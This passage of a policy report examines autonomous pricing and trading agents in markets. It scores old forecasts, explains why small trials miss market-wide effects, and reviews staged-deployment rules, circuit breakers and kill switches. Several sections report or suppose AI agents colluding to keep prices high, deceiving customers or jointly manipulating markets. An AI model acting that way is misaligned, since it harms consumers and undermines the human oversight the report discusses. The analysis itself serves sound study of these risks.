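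Schwalbe (2018) replied in *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion* that legal scholars had generally assumed algorithmic collusion to be exceptionally easy, while research by computer scientists and economists suggested that it was "not as rapid, easy, or even inevitable as often suggested." *Misunderstanding Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2020) quotes two harsher critics, one who called it "the closest ever our field came to science-fiction" and another who called it "fundamentally unimportant."

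Calvano and colleagues then showed in simulations that simple programs could learn to sustain high prices. In July 2020 an article by Calvano and colleagues cited both camps and called algorithmic collusion "a real problem for competition policy." The rise in margins at German petrol stations also fits the forecast, although researchers don't know how the software there worked.

Schwalbe was right about speed, at least for Q-learning. Sellers based on language models later reached high prices far more quickly.

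Despite the debate over them, the two forecasts could both be right. Ezrachi and Stucke wrote about what algorithms might do, and Schwalbe denied that it was inevitable. Neither forecast included a size or a date that later evidence could contradict.

### Regulators and fast trading

The SEC described parts of the flash crash in a public consultation, the *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), which it announced on 13 January, 113 days before the crash. It asked whether fast traders' quotes were "phantom liquidity that disappears when most needed by long-term investors." It also asked whether many firms with similar strategies could lose money at the same time and cause large price swings. A section on manipulation described traders who might use deceptive orders, or trigger other people's stop-loss orders, to start a sudden price move.

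On 6 May many firms did withdraw their quotes, and some stop-loss orders led to sales at absurd prices. But the crash didn't start with losses at fast trading firms, which appear to have made money that day. The SEC had also raised the possibility that competition among these firms made the market fairly stable. It noted that share trading had worked well during the 2008 financial crisis, and asked whether this meant the risks were under control.

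The SEC's consultation asked the right questions but did not lead to a full review. *Equity Market Structure Review Takes Shape* (Flanagan, 2014) quotes SEC commissioner Michael Piwowar's complaint that the agency had "effectively abandoned" the consultation. The SEC did act on a narrower proposal issued the same day, which became the market-access rule that Knight Capital broke in 2012.

*The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* (2012), a UK Government Office for Science report, drew on more than 150 experts and looked ahead to 2022. It concluded that computer trading had lowered transaction costs, and found no direct evidence that high-frequency trading had increased volatility. But it warned of "greater potential for periodic illiquidity", or short periods when it becomes hard to trade, because fast traders operate with little capital and have no duty to keep trading in a crisis.

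Flash crashes in 2013 and 2014 fit this forecast. It was easier to make than the SEC's would have been, because the British experts had already seen the 2010 crash and only had to predict something similar.

The experts also expected the number of people executing trades to keep falling, but thought people and machines would trade side by side for some time. People were still trading on the New York floor in 2020. The report's foreword describes a "relentless rise" in high-frequency trading, whose share of US trading had already peaked in 2009.

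### Social bots and smaller price steps

The early warnings about social bots came from people who had built some. In 2011 Yazan Boshmaf and colleagues at the University of British Columbia reported that they had run about 100 fake Facebook accounts for eight weeks. Up to 80% of the people they approached accepted a friend request. The researchers warned that such accounts could collect private information and spread propaganda. In 2012 Tim Hwang, Ian Pearce and Max Nanis wrote that groups of bots might also change how people in a community connect with one another, for better or worse.

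The prediction that bots could enter people's social networks without being noticed was correct. How much influence the bots then had is still disputed. A high acceptance rate for friend requests on Facebook shows that people will add strangers, but it doesn't measure whether they believe what those strangers say.

As Nasdaq prepared to cut its smallest price step from a sixteenth of a dollar to one cent, Vincent Darley, Alexander Outkin and colleagues forecast the effects for the exchange. They built a simulated market, with programs in place of dealers and investors, and published results in 2000. In the simulation, smaller steps could make it harder for the market to find the right price and could even widen spreads, partly because some traders profited from jumping ahead of other people's orders.

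Nasdaq made the change in 2001, and Hendrik Bessembinder found that quoted spreads then fell substantially. The simulation was wrong about which effect would be larger, but it had identified a real problem, queue-jumping, which may explain part of the harm that Breckenfelder found in Sweden.

### The halfway mark in web traffic

The clearest recent miss is a forecast by Prince, Cloudflare's CEO, of when bots would account for most web traffic. OECD's *Cloudflare CEO Predicts AI Bots Will Surpass Human Web Traffic by 2027* (2026) records the forecast on 19 March 2026, and Osmonbekov gives the predicted date more precisely as the end of 2027. Prince had expected the change to take about 21 months, but announced on 3 June, less than three months after the forecast, that bots had already passed people. IBM quotes Prince as writing, "Thought it would be end of 2027, then early 2027."

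Whether bots overtook humans in web traffic in June depends on the measure. The security company Thales dates the crossover to 2023. According to Cloudflare's own review of 2025, bots unrelated to AI already made half of all requests for web pages that January. By these measures, Prince may have been too late by several years or by a year and a half. An IBM specialist added that human visits are probably undercounted because a Google service stores copies of web pages.

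### How the forecasts scored

The table groups these forecasts by type of effect. Direct effects come from what the agents do, and responses come from how incumbents and operators react to those actions. Threshold effects appear only when stress or the number of agents passes some level.

| Kind | Effect | Who and when | Direction | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Repricers produce cyclical price wars | Kephart and colleagues, 2000 | Right | None given | Unclear |
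| Direct | Algorithms keep prices high without an agreement | Ezrachi and Stucke, 2015 | Probably right | None given | None given |
| Direct | Bots enter people's social networks | Boshmaf and colleagues, 2011 | Right | Disputed | Right |
| Response | Sellers race to change prices faster | Kephart and colleagues, 2000 | Wrong for many shops | None given | None given |
| Response | Websites charge programs for information | Kephart and colleagues, 2000 | Partly right, though many sites block them instead | None given | More than 20 years early |
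| Response | Smaller price steps widen spreads | Darley, Outkin and colleagues, 2000 | Wrong on average | Wrong | Does not apply |
| Threshold | Fast traders' quotes vanish under stress | SEC, 2010 | Right, but only a question | None given | None given |
| Threshold | Markets suffer brief spells of illiquidity | Government Office for Science, 2012 | Right | None given | Right, within a ten-year horizon |
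| Threshold | Bots pass half of web traffic | Prince, 2026 | Right | Does not apply | About 18 months too late |

Direct effects seem naturally easier to foresee than responses or thresholds. A researcher who knows a program's rule can work out or simulate what it will do. Predicting how people will respond also requires knowing what they want, what they will notice and how quickly they will learn.

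All three forecasts of direct effects were right or probably right about direction, while only one of the three forecasts of responses succeeded, and only partly. The forecasts of threshold effects also got the direction right, but they were weak on when the effect would happen or how large it would be.

Nine well-known forecasts are too few for a firm conclusion, and a list of forecasts leaves out any effect that none of them predicted. The table has no forecast of several outcomes described earlier. Margins at German petrol stations rose only where every nearby station had adopted the software. Some artists stopped uploading to a stock-image site before it admitted any AI images. People playing against a colluding algorithm undercut it even though this cost them money. All of these outcomes depended on how incumbents behaved or how many of them adopted the software, which supports the original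 idea, although somebody may have predicted them elsewhere.

IBM's point about advertising is the best counterexample, because it concerned a response to agents and the researchers made it when almost no agents bought anything. They could see the problem because a site funded by advertising gains nothing from a visitor that ignores advertisements. Responses may be easier to foresee when they follow from an obvious conflict over money.

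### Why old forecasts look better than they were

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told only some of them how it had ended. Those who were told an outcome judged it more likely than those who weren't, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know it.

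The SEC's consultation is easy to misread in this way. A reader who knows about the flash crash will notice the phrase "phantom liquidity" and may overlook the reassuring remarks about 2008. The consultation includes more than 100 questions, so some would probably have looked prophetic whatever happened next. Similarly, the Government Office for Science's *Future of computer trading in financial markets* (2012) offers four plausible futures, so one was likely to resemble the real one in some respects.

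People are also more likely to remember and cite successful forecasts than failed ones. Suppose 200 people each make a forecast and 20 are right. Later writers cite 15 of the 20 successes but only 9 of the 180 failures. A reader who checks the 24 cited forecasts will find that 63% were right, although only 10% of all the forecasts were. A single paper can also seem more accurate than it was, if people remember the price wars IBM forecast and forget its timetable.

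Judging fairly which effects were foreseen requires a complete list of forecasts, compiled before anyone knows the results. Each forecast should specify a measure, a date and a result that would prove it wrong.

### Forecasts to score later

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the broadest current set of warnings in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They expect three kinds of failure when many advanced AI agents interact: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. The paper also lists seven risk factors for these failures.

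Hammond and colleagues do not attach dates or probabilities to the risk factors, so they can't yet be scored. The tests below are one way to turn them into forecasts about markets and platforms, with the end of 2030 as the deadline:

| Risk factor | What would count as a success for the forecast |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries (some agents know things that others don't) | Agents often miss deals that would suit both sides because one side hid or misstated the facts |
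| Network effects (small changes spread through connected agents) | An error in one model disrupts sales at many unrelated shops on the same day |
| Selection pressures (training and competition favour some behaviour) | The agents that users keep deceive customers more often than the agents they replace |
| Destabilising dynamics (agents' reactions feed on one another) | Investigators trace a crash or runaway price to language-model agents reacting to one another |
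| Commitment and trust (agents can't make believable promises, or make rigid ones) | Shops turn away many genuine, profitable orders because they can't tell whom an agent represents |
| Emergent agency (a group gains abilities or goals that its members lack) | Agents jointly manipulate a market in a way that none of them can manage alone |
| Multi-agent security (groups of agents create new openings for attack) | Criminals defraud a marketplace with a group of agents that each look harmless |

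The test for destabilising dynamics is limited to language-model agents because Hammond and colleagues already use the 2010 flash crash as an example, and another crash among ordinary trading programs would show little about newer agents. Hammond and colleagues also expect instability to become more common as more fast-moving agents enter a system. Researchers could check this by comparing similar markets with different shares of these agents.

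To illustrate selection pressures, Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language-model agents played a cooperation game over several generations, and new agents could inherit the strategies of successful ones. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. Groups of GPT-4 agents began at around 70% and declined, and groups of Gemini agents often fell below 60%. The agents that did best in this game might be the most harmful as sellers, because sellers that readily cooperate with one another may also keep prices high.

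Forecasts about the web are easier to check. One specialist quoted by IBM expects changes in online advertising to affect the balance between bots and people before shopping agents do. Another expects more publishers to put their best material behind paywalls for human readers. Researchers could compare both forecasts with advertising revenue, the number of paywalled sites and the share of orders that agents place.

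Forecasts of how much work agents will do need an agreed starting point. According to Osmonbekov, the research firm PitchBook estimates that about $20 trillion of work could plausibly go to AI agents and that they now handle about 1% of it, or $200 billion. The startup Forsy estimates that agents produce $36 billion in economic value a year. A later estimate of $100 billion would look like nearly threefold growth from Forsy's figure but a 50% drop from PitchBook's.

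## Why small trials can miss market-wide effects

An operator that can't forecast how a market will respond to agents can let in a few and see what happens. But interference can distort the results, because one seller's agent can affect other sellers even if the operator chooses participants at random.

### Customers taken from the comparison group

Suppose ten sellers share 1,000 orders a day on a marketplace and earn $2 on each, or $200 a day per seller. The operator offers an agent that answers buyers' questions. It costs $15 a day and makes buyers 1.5 times as likely to choose a seller, but it doesn't bring any new buyers to the site. The operator gives it to randomly chosen sellers and compares their daily profits with everyone else's:

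| Sellers with the agent | Profit with it | Profit without it | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $200 | – |
| 1 | $271 | $190 | $80 |
| 5 | $225 | $160 | $65 |
| 9 | $192 | $138 | $54 |
| 10 | $185 | – | – |

A trial that gives the agent to five of the ten sellers shows a gain of $65 per seller, but only $25 of this is an improvement on the original $200. The other $40 is what each seller without an agent lost. If all ten adopt the agent, each ends up $15 below the original $200. The trial still correctly shows that each seller gains by adopting, whatever the others do, which is why all ten may adopt.

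Real trials have the same problem. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) cites an analysis of an eBay email marketing trial in which ignoring interference made the emails look about twice as effective as they were.

The error can be much larger when there are few firms. *Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover?* (Demiroglu, 2026) simulated markets in which firms used Q-learning to decide how much to produce and half the firms received a per-unit subsidy. In markets with four firms, subsidised firms' profits were about 150 units higher than the others'. Subsidising all four raised each firm's profit by only 46 units, because they all produced more and the price fell. Across markets of four to eight firms, comparing subsidised with unsubsidised firms overstated the effect of subsidising everyone by 230% to 430%. Machine-learning methods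 made the same error as simple ones when every market had the same share of subsidised firms.

A platform can reduce the error by choosing whom to randomise. *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (2026) cites earlier work showing that randomising the scarcer side of the market helps. If a site has far more rooms than guests, one guest's booking rarely takes a room that another guest wanted, so it is better to randomise guests than hosts. Changing the share of participants in the trial can also help, but Li and Zhao found in *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) that the share with the least bias leaves more random error. Columbia Business School describes a design that randomises buyers and sellers at the same time, which lets the platform measure competition on each side and correct for it.

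### When a small trial finds nothing

A small trial can miss an effect entirely. In German towns with two petrol stations, margins didn't change when one station adopted pricing software, but they rose when both did.

US regulators ran into a similar problem with short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back for less. The uptick rule restricted short sales while a share's price was falling. A pilot suspended the rule for some stocks, and in 2007 the regulators repealed it for all stocks. Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2020), in *Potential pilot problems*, found that short sellers became much more aggressive after the repeal, even in the pilot stocks, which were already exempt.

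Jones (2019) gives a likely reason. Some traders buy an index future when it is cheap and short every stock in the index at the same time. They could hardly do this when the pilot had freed only about a third of the stocks in the S&P 500 from short-selling restrictions. Similarly, an agent that helps its user only when most of the user's trading partners also have agents would look useless in a small trial.

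### Randomising whole markets or periods of time

If a company operates in many separate towns, it can give agents to every seller in some towns and to none in others. *Causal clustering* (2023) recommends this kind of design when the main concern is bias in the estimate of the overall effect.

Online markets rarely divide into fully separate parts. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) reports a pricing test on Airbnb that randomised individual listings in one part and whole groups of similar listings in the other. The difference between the two results gives a minimum estimate of how much interference between listings distorted the individual-listing test. The true distortion may be larger, because guests can also choose between listings in different groups.

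Another option is a switchback experiment, which turns the treatment on and off for the whole market, so treated and untreated sellers never compete at the same moment. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that compares a fare of $2 a mile with one of $2.20. The company divides 20,000 ride requests into 20 blocks of 1,000 and picks a fare at random for each block, so despite the large number of requests, it makes only 20 random choices.

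Effects can also carry over from one block to the next. Just after a fare change, drivers are still where they went under the old fare. If this lasts for 200 requests, the company can discard the first 200 in every block and keep the remaining 16,000. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that, in its model, the error in a standard switchback without this step shrinks no faster than the cube root of the trial's length grows, so halving the error takes a trial at least eight times as long. Discarding the start of each block doesn't fix the error that arises when riders know a lower fare is coming and wait for it.

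### Varying the share of agents

In a saturation design, researchers randomly assign each market a share of participants to treat, then randomly choose who gets the treatment within that market, as Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026) explain in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*. They can compare untreated participants in markets with different shares. Any difference beyond chance is a sign that the treatment has affected people who didn't receive it.

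Suppose 20 separate towns each have eight cleaning firms, and researchers test a pricing agent in four towns at each of five shares:

| Firms with agents in each town | Average price with agents | Average price without agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | $50.00 |
| 2 of 8 | $50.30 | $50.20 |
| 4 of 8 | $49.80 | $49.70 |
| 6 of 8 | $54.70 | $54.50 |
| 8 of 8 | $55.10 | – |

Within any one town, firms with and without agents charge almost the same, so an ordinary trial comparing them would find almost no effect. But prices at firms without agents jump by $4.80 when the number of agents rises from four to six. Suppose average prices in similar towns typically vary by about $2. The standard error of an average over four towns is then $2 ÷ √4, or $1, and the standard error of the difference between two of these averages is about $1.41. The $4.80 jump is about 3.4 times that, so it is unlikely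 to be due to chance.

The threshold is therefore at the fifth or sixth firm, and another round with five agents per town could show which. Comparing only towns with no agents and towns with eight would have revealed the rise of about $5 but not where it began. Researchers who stopped at four agents per town would have missed the rise.

In Demiroglu's simulation, varying the share of subsidised firms among 25%, 50% and 75% mostly solved the earlier problem. When the subsidies went to firms at random, machine-learning methods that took the share into account came within 9% of the true effect of subsidising everyone. But they had to extrapolate from 75% to 100%. If the cleaning firms' prices had jumped only when the last firm got an agent, trials at those three shares would not have detected the jump.

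Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, ran an experiment of this kind with real people. Groups of 20 repeatedly chose between two roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus up to 80 more, depending on the share of the group on the same road, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. Each day a message named the road that had been less crowded and warned that others might switch to it. These were the average trips, in minutes:

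| Agents in the group | People | Agents | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | – | 61.8 |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| 20 | – | 96 | 96 |

The agents, which used a small GPT model, almost always avoided the road named in the message, and people gradually learned to take it. With ten agents on one road, the ten people could still balance the traffic by taking the other. With 15 agents, there were too few people left to do this, and even their best response would have left the average trip at 70 minutes. A trial with five agents would have found no harm. In a trial with ten, the group average would still have looked fine, even though the agents' trips were nine minutes longer than people's.

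The all-human and all-agent groups played at other times, so those two rows are less comparable. The threshold may also vary with the software. The same warning pushed Claude and Gemini models towards the busier road, but they didn't jam it as persistently.

### Before and after everyone relearns

The result of a trial also depends on how long the other participants have had to adapt. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models a market in which each investor combines private information with what their software can infer from public records. In the main example, investors who make up 55% of the market upgrade to software that can read more past data. An investor whose software can already predict a company's sales from published reports has less use for a tip from a supplier, so they trade less on the tip and the price reflects less of the information in it.

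Shimao compares the market before the upgrade with three versions of what follows:

- **Immediate deployment:** the first auction after the upgrade, when all the software has learned only from the old market.
- **Frozen policies:** the market runs until it settles, and nobody's forecasting rules change. The new prices still enter the data that the rules use.
- **Full retraining:** everyone learns new rules from the new market, including investors who didn't upgrade.

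The answers differ considerably:

| Change since before the upgrade | Immediate deployment | Frozen policies | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| How precisely prices reveal private clues | −8% | −8% | −16% |
| What prices tell an observer with simple software | Not reported | +52% | +36% |
| What one more investor would gain by upgrading | Not reported | −74% | −56% |

The loss in precision of private information stays at 8% under frozen policies because, in this model, precision depends only on the investors' rules. Retraining doubles the loss, mainly because the investors who kept their old software relearned from prices that the upgraded software's trades had changed. The measure of precision fell from 2.26 to 1.99 when only these investors relearned, and hardly moved when only the upgraded investors did.

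A trial that ended after a day would therefore show about half of the eventual loss. A longer trial that banned software updates would miss the other half and overstate how much prices help people with simple software. The percentages come from one set of assumptions, but the directions of the effects seem more general. In 147 variations of the market that reached a stable equilibrium, observers with simple software always learned more from prices, and those with advanced software always learned less.

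### One agent each

Agents that work well alone can also interfere with one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent acting for a whole group of users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The users had to share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for adding code to a project before a deadline. Current models could handle each request individually, so differences between the two setups should come from coordination rather than skill at individual requests.

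Teams did worse than a single agent in all four settings, even when their members could message one another. With Claude Opus 5, teams sharing a computing budget completed work worth 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a single agent. In the code queue, the figures were 81% and 92%. At the clinic, teams found appointments for both the urgent patient and the patient who had to make way in 71% of cases, compared with 84% for a single agent. In group orders and bookings, a single agent was about twice as likely to honour a user's special request.

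The computing budget is the clearest example of how small trials can mislead. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The larger teams also had different jobs, which may explain part of the drop.

Some of the failures were easy to fix once the researchers had found them. In group bookings, agents often completed the order before reading a message about someone's request. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 bookings and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% honoured the request, compared with 46% without the block. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate to 95%, higher than the single agent's.

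The single agent had the advantage of seeing everyone's requests, which competing firms would not normally share. An agent that set prices for every seller in a market would also be running a cartel. The comparison is therefore more relevant to shared calendars and queues than to prices.

An agent's success can also depend on when it enters the market. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, simulated ten users who chose among competing AI systems to answer their questions. Qwen3, the model that scored best when tested alone, received 58% of the questions in the second half of the simulation when it was available from the start, but 36% when it arrived halfway through. The same seven systems competed during the second half in both cases, but with only ten users, chance could explain some of the gap.

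### Few markets, slow learning and rare crises

Experiments that compare whole markets need many markets. Four towns at each share were enough to detect a jump of almost $5 in the price of cleaning. It would take 32 towns at each share, or 160 in total, for a rise of $1, or 2%, to be twice its standard error. The estimated effect of joint pricing on US rents was even smaller, at about 1.7%. A national stock exchange may have no comparable market.

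*The role of pilot studies in financial regulation* notes that pilots can be expensive and can't be hidden from participants. It argues that financial regulators can often use existing data or established economic theory instead. Existing data are less helpful with new agents, because there are no records yet of markets where most participants use such agents.

Slow adaptation is a particular problem for switchbacks. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) points out that if a feature takes a week to have an effect, each block must last at least a week. Prices can take a year to respond to pricing software, so an experiment with 20 blocks would take 20 years. Saturation designs also depend on markets having settled. In Demiroglu's simulations of 12-firm markets, many of which had not settled, one estimate of the effect of subsidising everyone was −6.5,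 but the true effect was +11.2.

Trials are even less likely to catch effects that appear only under stress, such as the withdrawal of quotes in the 2010 flash crash. If a crash happens on one trading day in a thousand, a trial lasting 250 days has a 78% chance of including none. Adding markets helps only if they crash on different days. If it takes many agents selling at once to cause a crash, a trial with few agents might not produce one even when the market is under stress.

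## Rules that admit algorithms in stages, and how they have worked

Small trials can miss crashes and slow changes, so some regulators and operators use staged deployment, introducing agents in steps with limits and checks before each expansion. Trading firms and Wikipedia's volunteers already work under rules of roughly this kind. Circuit breakers limit the damage at any stage, though they don't control entry.

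| Rule | Who decides | What it limits | What allows expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTS 6 (EU) | Someone chosen by the trading firm's senior managers | The size and reach of a new algorithm's first deployment | The firm's own judgement |
| Market-access rule (US) | The broker | Orders that exceed its financial limits or look like mistakes | The broker raises its limits |
| Circuit breakers | Exchanges, with regulators' approval | All trading after a large price move | The pause ends |
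| Wikipedia's bot approvals | Experienced volunteers | The number of trial edits, then the task | A satisfactory trial |

### Limits that trading firms set for themselves

RTS 6, the EU's technical standard for firms that trade by algorithm, has applied since January 2018. Firms must test a new or substantially changed algorithm away from the live market. When they first deploy it, they must set limits on how many securities it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and how many trading venues it uses. They must also be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Every year, they must stress-test their systems to check that they can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

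The standard doesn't specify how long the first stage lasts or what results justify raising the limits. Its tests also focus on the firm's own systems. A firm can double its message traffic in a test, but it can't reproduce how rivals' programs will react. The mutual fund's algorithm in the flash crash might have passed, since it sold 9% of trading volume as its owner intended.

The EU's markets regulator reviewed the rules for algorithmic trading in 2021 and found no fundamental problems. But it relied largely on consultation responses, not on a comparison with similar firms outside the rules.

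Preset limits worked better than warnings when a Citigroup trader in London made a large mistake in May 2022. The trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order worth $444 billion. The bank's controls automatically blocked $255 billion of it, but none rejected the whole order. The rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators, who apply their own version of RTS 6, found that the trader could dismiss a pop-up of warnings without reading them all.

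The US market-access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. Some brokers had been letting clients send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's name without checking them. The checks must stop an order if it would exceed the broker's preset credit or capital limits, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

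Knight Capital's failure came after the rule took effect, but Knight had not automated the limit that might have contained its losses. The case is therefore better evidence of weak compliance than of whether the required checks work. It also shows that installing new code in stages reveals little until the code handles real orders.

### Stopping the whole market

US exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These two thresholds don't cause a pause after 3:25 pm. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Shorter pauses apply to individual securities.

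The 7% threshold stopped trading on four days in March 2020:

| Date | Fall in the S&P 500 by the close |
|---|---|
| 9 March | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 5.2% |

Prices fell further after three of the pauses and partly recovered after the fourth. No day reached the 13% threshold, but nobody knows whether any would have without the pauses. The five-second pause in the flash crash is stronger evidence that pauses work, since prices steadied as soon as trading resumed, though a single case could be a coincidence.

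Pausing trading in one security can also disrupt the pricing of others. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 securities, many of them funds that hold shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying one and selling the other. They can't do this reliably when trading in either keeps pausing.

A badly chosen threshold may speed up a fall. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and closed it for the rest of the day at 7%. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the system. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues argue that investors who expect a closure have a reason to sell before it, which makes the closure more likely. China's thresholds were so close together that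 selling after the pause could quickly trigger the closure. Those four days were also a bad time for Chinese shares, so the rule probably wasn't the only cause of the falls.

### Fifty edits on Wikipedia

On the English Wikipedia, someone who wants to run a bot first describes its task on a public page. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a small team of experienced volunteers, can then allow a trial, often of about 50 edits. Other editors check the results and may object. Approval covers only the task described, so a bot that fixes links can't start rewriting articles without a new request. Administrators can block a bot that later malfunctions.

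A trial of 50 edits can catch common errors but not rare ones:

| Share of edits that are wrong | Chance of no errors in 50 edits | Chance of no errors in 500 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | Almost zero |
| 2% | 36% | Almost zero |
| 0.2% | 90% | 37% |

A bot that makes one mistake in 500 edits will therefore usually pass its trial, and will make about 200 mistakes in its first 100,000 edits. Wikipedia can accept this because anyone can undo an edit. Sales are harder to undo, which is a reason to use longer trials or lower limits in markets.

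Geiger and Halfaker found that real conflicts between Wikipedia's bots were rare, which is consistent with the approval process working. But conflicts might have been rare anyway, and there is no similar Wikipedia without approvals to compare it with. The trials are also a poor way to detect indirect effects. Editors can judge whether each of 50 reversals was correct, but they can't tell whether newcomers whose edits are reversed will be less likely to stay, which was the main concern about automated policing.

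### Removing the reward for speed

An exchange can change how much algorithms gain from speed, rather than control which ones enter. In the simple sniping model, the spread would disappear if dealers always had time to cancel outdated quotes.

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to orders. IEX, which became a US stock exchange in 2016, delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second. Delaying everyone equally doesn't change whether the dealer's cancellation or the sniper's order arrives first. IEX avoids this problem for certain orders whose prices follow the best quotes elsewhere by updating those prices itself without the delay.

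The Canadian exchange Alpha gave dealers more direct protection in September 2015. It added a random delay of one to three milliseconds to orders that accept a quote, but let some orders that post quotes skip the delay. This gives dealers time to cancel their quotes, but it also lets them back out when they see part of a large order trading elsewhere. A pension fund placing the large order may then find that the quotes it wanted are gone.

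Studies of the change disagree. A 2018 working paper from the Bank of Canada found no evidence that it affected trading costs across the market. *The Value of a Millisecond*, by Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues, reported that the change harmed liquidity in the wider Canadian market. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so neither result isolates the effect of the delay.

Batch auctions go further by collecting orders for a short period and matching them all at one price. Taiwan's stock exchange provides a rare test because it did the reverse: on 23 March 2020, it replaced auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading. As described earlier, liquidity improved for small and medium-sized companies, but individual investors in smaller stocks lost more.

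The improvement in liquidity is evidence against five-second auctions, at least for smaller stocks. It is weaker evidence against the auctions that Budish and colleagues proposed, which would take place every tenth of a second. A trader who wants to hedge a purchase in another market takes a much bigger risk by waiting five seconds than a tenth of a second. The larger losses of individual investors are evidence in favour of auctions.

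The timing makes both results less certain. Taiwan switched during the pandemic panic, on the same day the New York Stock Exchange closed its floor. It also introduced new order types. All its shares switched together, so no similar Taiwanese shares were still trading in auctions for comparison.

The exchange Cboe already runs auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second for European shares, but they run beside continuous markets, and traders choose which orders to send to the auctions. The auctions' results therefore can't show what would happen if every order had to go through one.

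### Agents at banks and brokers

Most rules for trading algorithms assume that a professional firm has tested the program. In 2026 some retail brokers began to let customers connect language-model agents to their accounts. US brokers' automatic checks apply to orders from both people and agents, but a limit on each order doesn't limit the total across many customers. With a cap of $10,000 per order, agents acting for 50,000 customers could still sell $500 million of the same stock in a minute.

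Other financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Before admitting these agents, firms need a way to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what that person had authorised it to do. It is also unclear who should compensate a customer when an agent makes a costly mistake.

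In March 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, saw little immediate danger from advanced AI. It saw little evidence that firms were using the technology for core decisions such as lending and trading (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). One reason was that firms thought the risks of using such unpredictable systems outweighed the gains.

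That caution limits the use of agents without a formal rule, but it could fade quickly as the technology improves. The committee also noted that a firm deciding whether to use agents may not account for harm to others, such as more payment fraud or sharper price movements. It asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, to study agents in payments and financial markets.

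By October, many firms had begun to give agents limited powers. Business Quarter reported that 80% of respondents to the full joint survey by the Bank and the FCA used agents to support decisions that people controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. Agents had what the survey called conditional autonomy at 22% of firms, and broad autonomy at only 2%. These figures don't show how important the agents' tasks were. In November, the committee still considered the use of agents in the most critical financial functions to be limited.

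The Bank's main test so far is Project Logos, which simulates AI agents acting as portfolio managers. The Bank is working on it with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, says that Germany's central bank is also involved and that the project aims to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding, or many traders buying or selling together.

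Herding can be dangerous even if each agent looks safe alone. Suppose ten funds each hold $1 billion of a bond, and each fund's agent has a 10% chance of selling everything on a bad day. If the agents decide independently, the chance that at least eight sell is about four in ten million. If all ten use the same model and react identically, it is 10%. The expected total sale is $1 billion in both cases, and testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the difference in risk.

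Project Logos may also help the Bank test remedies. Breeden mentions giving agents goals that account for the public interest, and using market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches in a crash caused by faulty AI. A simulation can show whether these remedies work on the simulated agents, but not how many real funds will use similar models or how the funds' human managers will respond.

Officials at the Bank have emphasized different aspects of human control. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, argued in a 2024 speech that trading algorithms need internal limits and human oversight, including a kill switch, though Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* notes that he was giving personal views. Breeden said in June 2026 that it was probably unrealistic to rely on a person to approve every action an agent takes. The two positions are compatible, since a person can have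 the power to stop a program without approving each trade. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, also called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

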